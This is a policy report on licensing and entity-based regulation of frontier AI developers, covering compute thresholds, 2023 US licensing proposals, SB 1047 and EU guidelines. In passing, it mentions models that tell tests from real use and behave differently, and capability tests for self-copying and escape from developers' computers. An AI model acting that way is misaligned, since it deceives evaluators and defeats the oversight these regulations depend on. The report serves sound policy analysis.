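# Licensing and Entity-Based Regulation of Frontier AI Developers

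## What it means to license or regulate an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten of them in the United States and put the cost of their systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Entity-based regulation applies to such a company because of its size, spending or activities. It governs the company's conduct as a whole, including how it secures its computers, who on its staff is responsible for risk, and what it does with AI it has not released. Licensing is a strict form of entity-based regulation in which the company needs permission to operate, and a public authority can refuse that permission, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

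The United States has no federal licence of this kind. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers share models with federal evaluators. According to a 2026 paper from the Hoover Institution, the order explicitly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Licensing therefore remains a proposal, though some state laws already contain parts of it.

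### Models, weights and training compute

A model here is a large neural network. It converts an input, such as a question, into numbers, performs a vast number of additions and multiplications on them, and converts the result into text or an image. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains that a learning algorithm, not a programmer, derives the rules for these calculations from the training data by trial and error, and that nobody can currently read the resulting software the way an engineer reads an aircraft's autopilot code.

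Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or consent, so theft is a major concern. Some companies publish their weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Others keep them secret and sell access to the model over the internet through a programming interface, or API.

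Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a network that uses all its parameters on every token (word fragment), a common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with one trillion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens requires about 10^26 FLOP, the usual threshold in US state law.

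Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because they can define it and a company can measure it. Toner and Fist (2023), in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which drew on workshops with academics, industry and civil society, added that among models of the same type, more training compute goes with greater capability. But compute measures what went into the model, and developers continue to change a model's abilities afterwards by training it further on special material (fine-tuning), connecting it to other software, or giving it more time to work on each question.

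### A use, a model or a company

A law on AI can target a particular use, as traffic law does when it forbids drivers to hold a phone at the wheel. That rule applies to the driver regardless of who made the phone or how good it is. Identity fraud is a crime with or without AI. In 2025, Texas legislators went further and considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance to write risk plans.

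Drug approval targets a product. The regulator examines one medicine, decides whether it can be sold, and repeats the process for the firm's next one. Model-based regulation of AI is similar in that the rules apply because of a property of a particular model, such as its training compute.

Bank supervision is a familiar example of regulating companies. A supervisor examines a bank's capital, controls and managers for as long as the bank is in business, rather than approving each loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that a drug already on the market seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think frontier AI is more like banking.

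Financial regulators have argued for years over whether to regulate activities or firms. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, criticizes the debate as imprecise. It defines activity-based rules as those that constrain one activity directly and on its own, and entity-based rules as those that constrain a combination of activities at the level of the firm. Banks need entity-based rules because the dangers come from combining activities that don't look alarming separately, such as taking deposits that customers can withdraw tomorrow and lending the money for thirty years.

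The paper also gives a test for choosing between rules on activities and rules on firms. Rules on an activity make sense where the activity can fail even though the firms performing it stay healthy, while rules on firms make sense where a firm's failure causes its activities to fail too. A rough AI equivalent of the second case would be a saboteur on a developer's staff who gains control of the systems the developer uses to check all its models.

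A government can regulate both individual firms and particular activities. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) recounts that after the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators both designate individual nonbank financial firms for heightened oversight by the Federal Reserve and recommend rules for particular activities across an industry. The second power was weaker because the recommendations were not binding.

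### What triggers the rules, and what the rules demand

"Model-based" and "entity-based" can each describe either of two parts of a law. The coverage trigger is the legal test that decides whether a company or model falls under the rules, and the substance is the duties that follow. As the grid shows, a law with a training-compute threshold need not be a law about models, though people often confuse the two parts and assume it must be.

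| | Duties about particular models | Duties about the company as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **A model triggers the rules** | A developer trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and must evaluate that model and reduce its risks. | A developer trains one model above 10^26 FLOP and must then guard against insider threats throughout the company. |
| **A fact about the company triggers the rules** | A developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and must publish, for each model it offers the public, an account of how that model should behave. | A developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to its board. |

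The example with the 10^25 threshold is close to existing European law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). The other three examples combine triggers and duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan outline as possibilities, though they don't endorse any particular duty.

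In the design with a 10^26 threshold and company-wide duties, a company becomes subject to the duties once it trains a model above the threshold. Those duties also cover its smaller models and matters other than models, such as staff vetting. Conversely, a trigger based on company spending can lead to paperwork about specific models.

Actual statutes combine rules based on the model with rules based on the company. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the 10^26 training-compute threshold but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules for frontier AI, found whistleblower protections in most of them. These protections govern how a company treats its employees, even if the law applies to the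 company because of one model's training compute.

How much anyone has to know about a model depends partly on what triggers the law. An accountant can check a spending trigger, and records of hardware use can settle most questions about a compute trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers triggers based on test results, such as a model's score at finding weaknesses in software, and says these may be appropriate where the aim is to discourage misuse of such abilities. Somebody then has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies.

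### Registration, licence, approval and supervision

Lawmakers' terms for official permission overlap heavily, but the arrangements they describe differ in what the authority can refuse at the outset or withdraw later.

Registration means filing information before acting, and the authority has no discretion to refuse. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, liken it to ticking a box. One of their examples is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to register with the Department of Justice within ten days of agreeing to act for a foreign government or other foreign principal. The government does not decide whether they are good enough for the work, but it can punish them for wilfully failing to register.

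Hadfield has proposed registration for the most advanced AI models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data it used, how many parameters the model has, where the data came from, what tests it ran and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. The scheme goes beyond a filing requirement, though, because commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration is valid. The government could not refuse to register a developer at the outset, but it could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.

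A licence permits something that the law otherwise prohibits. An authority reviews the applicant before deciding whether to grant a licence, and can later suspend or revoke it. Doctors and lawyers are licensed this way. If AI developers were too, the authority would decide whether a company is fit to train or deploy frontier models, and revoking its licence would stop all the work the licence covers.

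Product approval gives the authority a similar power over one product at a time. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves the design of an aircraft and separately approves the manufacture of copies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses this as a pattern for AI and considers three points at which a government could withhold approval: before training, before release of the weights and before access through an API. A refusal at any of these points holds up only one model, and the developer can carry on with the rest of its business. A mistaken refusal would therefore harm the developer, but much less than losing its licence would.

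Under continuing supervision, the authority inspects a company, demands records, orders changes and penalises failures while the company operates, without a single decision to approve or refuse it. The authority can withdraw permission to operate only if the law also requires a licence. Nuclear regulation combines licensing and supervision, since each plant needs an operating licence for its site and inspections continue for as long as it runs.

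The name of a regulatory scheme often doesn't match what it does. Guha and colleagues point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use, so registration is effectively approval. A US vaccine licence involves trial data on the product and in some cases an inspection of the manufacturer. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* covers nearly all of these schemes under the term "license", which it defines to include permits, approvals, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". The narrower meanings still matter for policy, because a government that can only receive forms has much less power than one that can close a company's laboratories.

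### Model evaluations, and the appeal of doing without them

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. To test capability, evaluators give the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or solving problems in a biology laboratory. To test propensity, meaning what the model does when it has a choice, they put it in a range of situations and record how often it deceives people, flatters them or treats groups unequally. To test safeguards, they use disguised requests and other tricks, known as jailbreaks, to try to get help that the developer meant the model to refuse. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) puts safeguard tests under capability, but keeping them separate is clearer, since a model may have the knowledge to make a weapon and still have safeguards that reliably keep users from getting that knowledge.

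The results do not substitute for one another. A model that can write an attack program may never do so unprompted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), following a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, stresses that success at a task is weak evidence of when a system will attempt it. A safeguard that works in the laboratory may also fail once the model has the tools and permissions it is given in deployment.

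Nearly all useful evaluations observe a model's behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that researchers do not yet understand the inside of a model well enough to judge its safety from there. But behaviour under test can mislead. Some models can tell a test from real use and act differently, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

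Product approval is hard to copy for AI. A drug company can draw on established science when it chooses which risks to look for and how to run a trial. Hadfield argues that AI has no equivalent, and that the adversarial tests developers run on their models are mostly improvised and keep changing. Guha and colleagues add that crash tests imitate real car accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose from which to derive a test. Its developer will also update it after approval, so the regulator has to decide which updates are large enough to require a new application.

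Companies are easier to examine than models. An inspector can find out who has access to the weights, whether the security team has tested its own defences, who has authority to stop a release, and whether the company did what its published safety framework promised. Toner and Fist found in 2023 that existing standards, such as the widely used ISO 27001 for information security, already covered much of the security side, but they thought it premature to write model assessments into law because no agreed set of tests existed. Schuett and colleagues assume in their advice that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed technical rules.

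A regime that examined the developer and not the model would be attractive because it could begin with the methods that auditors and bank supervisors already use. But whether a developer's safety practices are adequate may depend partly on its models, just as how strong a building's locks should be depends partly on what is inside. The regime might therefore still require a judgement about the model at some point. That could be when a legislature chooses which companies to cover, when an inspector decides how much security is enough, when a developer starts using a new system for its own research, or only when an authority has to decide whether to make the company stop.

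## The licensing proposals of 2023 and their successors

Most of the licensing plans proposed in Washington in 2023 required an assessment of a model before its developer could release it. On 16 May that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill with a licensing office in July, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI licences in September. Congress passed none of these proposals, but later designs reuse many of their parts.

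### What Altman and the senators proposed

Altman outlined his proposal in answer to Senator John Kennedy. According to HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*, he wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. Developers would have to meet safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent auditors would check compliance. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), the agency could be American or global.

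Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he asks for an agency that could put a company out of business, and Altman agrees that it should have that power. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside Altman, preferred to build on existing regulators, though she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence. Like Graham, Senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

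Warren and Graham's bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, dealt with large online platforms in general. Lenhart (2023) reviewed the 158-page bill in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*. A new commission would include an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms, and a platform would need a licence once it passed certain thresholds for monthly users and annual sales. Lenhart expected the definition of a dominant platform to cover generative AI tools as well as social networks and online shops. Each year the platform's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would jointly certify that it was following the bill's other rules, on matters such as privacy, content moderation and favouring its own products.

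The bill allowed the office to revoke a platform's licence if the platform had "engaged in repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct", the misconduct had harmed people such as users or employees, and the platform had taken no measures to address it.

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework is much shorter and deals with AI directly. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body and file information about their models. Licence holders would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Under the framework, the oversight body itself could audit companies seeking licences, although WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level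 AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described these as independent third-party audits of models. Conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff were meant to limit industry capture.

The framework contains no revocation clause. A licence that depends on four programmes presumably lapses or becomes revocable when a developer abandons them, but the senators specified no grounds or procedure for revocation, and no period for correcting failures. They also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, so it is unclear how much discretion the body would have had to reject an applicant.

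### Conditions about the company and about the model

The table sorts the main conditions by whether they concern the company or a particular model.

| Proposal | About the company | About the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Altman's testimony** | Loss of the licence for breaking safety standards | Licence needed above a certain scale of capabilities; tests for dangerous capabilities; independent audits against the standards |
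| **Warren and Graham's bill** | Licence needed above certain levels of users and sales; yearly certification by three executives; revocation for repeated misconduct | None specific to AI models |
| **Blumenthal and Hawley's framework** | Risk management; data governance; incident reporting; audits of applicants | Licence needed for sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses; information filed about models; pre-deployment testing |

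Altman's version depends almost entirely on tests, first to apply the capability threshold and then to decide whether the developer meets the standards and keeps its licence.

Testing matters more in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework than a count of its programmes suggests. Three of the four concern how the company runs itself, which makes the framework look more balanced, but pre-deployment testing is the only one likely to expose a dangerous model before the public gets it. Incident reports are filed after something has gone wrong, data governance reveals little about what a finished model can do, and a risk-management programme depends on some estimate of the model's abilities.

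The framework would require a developer to maintain a testing programme, but it sets no score that the developer's models must reach. An oversight body could therefore enforce the condition even if the tests were quite poor, by checking that the developer ran them, recorded the results and acted on them. The licence would then depend on the company's diligence, and a diligent company could still release a dangerous model.

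Warren and Graham avoided the problem by looking at size and past conduct, which their office could have judged from user counts, sales figures and findings of illegality. For frontier AI, revocation would come too late, because the office could revoke a licence only after repeated misconduct had hurt people. A developer with a very capable model but few customers would not have needed a licence.

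### Licensing development or deployment

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest treatment of licensing that year. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They distinguished two points at which a government could require a licence.

A deployment licence would work roughly like drug approval. The developer would have to show that it meets a set of safety standards before releasing a new frontier model widely, and keep meeting them afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before release. Developers also use models internally and have paid testers try them, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release a model, instead using it to create intellectual property that it sells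 in some other form.

A development licence would start earlier, with conditions that could include security against theft, a register of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues found precedents in other fields. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone can test them. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspections.

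Most of these conditions concern the company, and there may be no model to test at the first inspection. Development licensing is therefore the part of the 2023 literature closest to entity-based regulation, though its supporters usually presented it as an addition to product approval.

In a one-sentence footnote, Anderljung and colleagues added that a government could license either the activity or the entity at both stages. They took the idea no further, but it produces four quite different regimes:

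- **Development, by activity:** the developer needs permission for each large training run.
- **Development, by entity:** the developer needs permission to be in the business of training frontier models, and can then start new runs without asking again.
- **Deployment, by activity:** the developer needs permission for each release.
- **Deployment, by entity:** the developer needs permission to release frontier models in general, and applies the safety standards to each one itself.

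The safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed rely heavily on model evaluations. Developers would assess which dangerous capabilities a model has and how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. The assessed risk would determine the terms of release. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If the results were inconclusive, the developer might limit who receives the weights and monitor new evidence for perhaps twelve months. A model with some severe risks but also safe uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. If the developer could not control a severe risk, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

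Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the field did not yet have "a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods" for this, and they listed qualities that future tests should have, including objectivity, low cost and a strong connection to real danger. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate.

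### More detailed designs

*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea of approval into a procedure, based mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft designs. It begins when a developer plans a training run above a compute threshold:

1. The developer applies for a Training Authorization. It submits details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how capabilities will progress, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
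2. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides draw up a Certification Basis. The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each of them.
3. After training, the developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card setting out how the developer may deploy it, along with instructions for keeping it safe after release.

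Aviation's safety record makes it an attractive model. According to the report, American commercial aviation had only two fatalities from 2010 to the time of writing, with more than ten million flights a year. The report also describes the origin of modern drug regulation. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and more than 100 people died because it contained a poison used as antifreeze. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

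The drug story is an imperfect analogy for AI. A laboratory found the poison as soon as it tested for toxicity, so the company could have found it too, and the law only had to require a kind of test that already existed. For frontier AI, *Certified Safe* says that writing a complete list of safety requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them are major unsolved challenges. It also warns that a developer might deploy a model internally without approval, that a compute threshold may be a poor way to filter out safe models, and that regulation could slow American innovation. Its first urgent recommendation is to improve evaluation techniques. A government that adopted steps 2 and 3 before that work was done could end up approving models on weak evidence or refusing nearly all of them.

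This problem affects the authorization to train less, because a regulator can verify security measures and stop an insecure developer from starting a run even without a trustworthy test for the finished model.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wanted Congress to enact the Blumenthal-Hawley framework and suggested details. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) called for specific criteria for which systems need a licence. The oversight body would adjust these criteria as training methods became more efficient, since what matters is the capability a developer gets from its computation. A fast-track exemption would clear systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as software for detecting fraud or forecasting demand.

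The group named three topics for the licensing body to examine: information security, the effectiveness of technical safeguards, and the model's dangerous capabilities. The first is mainly about the company, and the other two are about the model. Developers would have to supply analyses of the model's ability to write malware, design bioweapons, replicate itself and deceive people.

The group also recommended strict liability for AI that causes more than $100 million in damage, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. It argued that any sufficiently specific standard of care could be obsolete within a few years. That argument also counts against detailed licence conditions. An agency could update them often, but it would need staff who keep up with the industry.

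The campaign group ControlAI spread licensing along the supply chain. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Developers training a model above 10^25 FLOP | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut down a system whose risk is unacceptable |
| **Compute** | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on customers' identity |
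| **Application** | Developers building on a licensed model | Modified models stay within the safety rules, with automatic approval if capabilities do not rise significantly |

The compute licence would cover data centres much smaller than the largest ones. A facility at the threshold of 10^17 operations per second would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger the training licence. The low threshold makes more sense if a developer might split a run among several facilities. Because the duties concern hardware and customers, a regulator could enforce them without knowing how any model behaves.

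ControlAI's proposal sets fairly observable conditions for granting some licences, but its grounds for revoking them are much harder to assess. The regulator could revoke a company's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges if the company broke any of four prohibitions, which would apply even to models below the thresholds. The proposal prohibits AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that escapes its designated environment, AI that improves or develops other AI systems, and AI built without a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous capabilities. An investigator might establish from a company's records that it had used AI to develop AI, but deciding whether a system surpasses human intelligence requires a contentious capability evaluation.

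### Barriers to entry and the motives of incumbents

A common objection to licensing is that it keeps new companies out. An established company can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over a large business, while a newcomer has to pay before it earns anything. Lenhart notes that critics raise this objection mostly against schemes that require approval for every product in a risky field, such as hiring. The Warren-Graham bill addressed it by requiring licenses only for dominant platforms, though smaller commercial services would still have had to follow its privacy rules.

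The objection is weaker for a licence confined to frontier developers. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million each, and a company that can raise that much can probably afford an application. Delay could still hurt a new company, since licensed incumbents could keep selling while it waited for a decision. Smaller companies would also face costs if the rules applied beyond frontier developers, as ControlAI's application licence could. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers and warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise.

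Altman's testimony raised a related suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to protect its lead. Graham asked him why he was so willing to have an agency, and Altman answered that the technology had serious downsides as well as benefits. The positions of other large companies do not settle the question, since IBM opposed a new agency while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. By May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for licensing. Altman would probably have kept asking for licensing if it had been a dependable advantage for OpenAI, although he may have recalculated as the politics changed. His original proposal also had a capability threshold, which would have spared small developers until they approached the frontier.

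Lenhart told WIRED that she doubted one body could have the technical and legal knowledge to oversee AI in fields as different as self-driving cars, health care and housing. This is a strong objection to the part of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework that covers high-risk uses. It is a weaker objection to licensing a handful of frontier developers, because their regulator would need deep knowledge of only one industry.

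### From a licence to a federal testing programme

Congress never voted on these proposals, so there are no voting records to help explain why they failed. The Warren-Graham bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* page lists no later action. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but the year ended without one.

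The record suggests some likely reasons why the September framework did not become law. KTVZ reported at the time, in *Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham want a new agency to regulate tech*, that Congress had already spent years failing to agree on new rules for large technology companies. Turning the framework into a statute would also have meant settling matters that its short text left open. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that licensing AI firms properly first requires definitions of safety, responsibility and harm. Expert support was also conditional, since Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was premature for the models of the day. The mood changed after the 2023 hearing, when safety had been the main concern. In 2025, Altman talked to senators about how America could keep winning.

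Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which relies on the Department of Energy rather than an independent licensing body. The department would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days, offering standardized and classified tests of how likely AI systems are to cause certain incidents, according to AGORA's summary of the act. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over materials on request, potentially including code, training data and model weights, as PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* explains. Legisletter's *S. 2938* page gives the fine for refusing as at least $1 million a day.

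Developers would have to take part in the tests, but the department would have no general power to regulate a developer whose model did badly. In that respect the programme is closer to compulsory registration than to a licence. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless called it a de facto regulatory scheme because of the penalties, and predicted that it would grow into active regulation. The department would also send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight every year, so the tests could supply the evidence for a later licensing law. The bill provides no new money for the tests or the recommendations.

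The Act keeps the testing from the 2023 framework but drops the requirements for risk management, data governance and incident reporting. The two senators moved further from regulating the company and made federal oversight depend more on how much the tests can reveal. The bill remained in the Senate Commerce Committee, but a broad 2026 bill from Senator Blackburn's office, which also covers children's online safety and AI companions, includes an evaluation programme of the same name and requires participation in it.

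## The case for regulating developers instead of models

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would make federal oversight depend on tests of individual models. Less than three months before its introduction, Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for regulating developers instead. Under their proposal, whether the rules for frontier AI apply would depend on a fact about the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, and many of the rules would concern how the company behaves. Some of their arguments support company-wide duties but don't show that coverage must also depend on facts about the company.

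Their main example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The final version would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as certain events causing mass casualties or over $500 million in damage.

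### Training compute as a measure of risk

A compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A definition based on these proxies can easily stop serving its purpose, especially once developers have a reason to stay under the threshold.

Compute tracked capability fairly well as long as developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between pretraining compute and prediction error. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total.

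OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, got much of its improvement from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI used it to train o1 to reason at length before replying. o1 was much better than other frontier models at maths and coding, and it improved further when it had more time to think. This extra thinking uses inference-time compute, the compute used to run a trained model, which is not counted towards a training threshold. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that still beat many frontier models at maths and coding.

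Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, and rough arithmetic supports them. Research from Microsoft put the model at about 100 billion parameters, though they caution that the figure could be wrong. At six operations per parameter per token, OpenAI would have needed about 167 trillion training tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. With 36 trillion tokens, a figure used in a worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the total would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well under California's threshold but over the European one. The estimate isn't conclusive, because it leaves out reinforcement learning and assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token, but it suggests that o1-mini is better evidence against SB 1047's specific threshold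 than against all compute thresholds.

California's legislators had also considered a remedy in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which extended to any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, they dropped that clause and added the cost requirement, which could only narrow the law. The clause might not have covered o1-mini, since the clause referred to general performance and o1-mini was strongest in maths and coding.

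The objection has since become stronger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model can sample many answers or reason for longer, though these figures are illustrative. The EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and Britain's non-statutory code all focus on training, and Ansari found that none of them imposes duties tied to inference.

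### Counting the operations

Any threshold needs a rule for what to count. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the stages after pretraining used 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan listed several questions that a legislature would have to answer. Eleven days later, the European Commission published guidelines that deal with some of them.

| Ball and Ramakrishnan's question | The Commission's answer |
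|---|---|
| Does compute count if the developer used it to generate synthetic training data? | Yes for private data, including samples the developer discarded. No for publicly accessible data. |
| Do failed experiments count? | Not if they helped only through lessons that people learnt. Compute that directly updates the model's parameters does count. |
| If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? | No specific answer. In general, developers count whatever contributed to the model's capabilities. |
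| Does learning after deployment count? | No specific answer, but developers must monitor the total throughout the model's life. |
| If a covered model discovers the architecture for a smaller model, is the smaller one covered too? | No specific answer. |

Regulators can evidently settle some of these questions and can tolerate imprecision, since the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that each question has several reasonable answers, so two American states with the same threshold could reach different conclusions about one model. Developers could also arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and regulators would then have to spend their time auditing training runs with little gain in safety.

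The Commission's guidelines make such an arrangement easier through their treatment of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small one's total, though the compute used to generate private training data does. The small model may therefore have much of the large one's ability and still fall below the threshold.

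The question about AI-discovered architectures is harder. The guidelines exclude research that helps a later model only through what humans learnt from it. That exclusion might not apply if an AI system did the research and passed the result straight to the next training run. The Commission would then have to decide how much of the first model's compute to attribute to the second.

### A filter for the largest models

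Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these weaknesses and propose a narrower use for the threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets, and the burden falls on companies that can afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler agreed that capability tests are a better guide to danger, but such tests come too late for a first filter.

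*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), to which Heim also contributed, updated this defence for the European Commission's research service. It recommends setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising the European figure to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. This approach works as long as the largest training runs remain a reasonable guide to which models are most advanced, even if the level of danger associated with 10^26 FLOP changes from year to year. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it separately under the AI Act.

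Erben and colleagues concede that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They also warn that each counting rule gives developers an incentive to find an architecture that follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. They add that their recommendations would probably have been different if they had written a year earlier.

Their filter is a good way to find frontier companies, because any company with one of the 20 largest models is very likely to be a frontier developer, and there are few such companies. It works less well if the duties apply only to the models it picks out, because a model like o1-mini could escape them even though its developer has a larger model on the list. To solve this, a law could use the large model to identify the company and then apply duties to everything the company does. The trigger would still be model-based, but the duties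 would be the kind that Ball and Ramakrishnan want.

### Rewarding developers for not looking

A legislature could instead make the rules apply once a model shows a dangerous property, such as a robust tendency to deceive people. Maldonado makes a similar proposal in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Congress would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk.

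Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a trigger based on findings of danger would discourage developers from investigating their models. A developer that investigated and found its model dangerous would come under the rules, while one with an equally dangerous model could stay outside them by not investigating. The public would also lose information, because it relies heavily on developers' own research to learn what their models can do.

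This argument is convincing where coverage depends only on what a developer has found in its own model. It is weaker where someone else can test the model, or where another fact already brings the developer under the law. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should not count as a systemic risk. This gives the developer a reason to run tests, but also a reason to prefer poor scores.

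Under entity-based rules, developers still have an incentive not to look too closely at their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, for example, a duty to disclose major new capabilities and dangerous propensities that the developer has discovered. A covered company can't escape the regime by declining to look, but it can avoid an embarrassing disclosure that way. They partly address this by having the company also report what tests it used, so a developer that had hardly looked would have to admit it.

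Capability triggers can also take effect too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and want regulation to help society learn about such properties before anyone is sure of them. A trigger that requires clear evidence cannot do that. In a note, they cautiously accept that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose system clearly exhibits highly dangerous capabilities. Such a trigger would work better alongside another trigger than alone.

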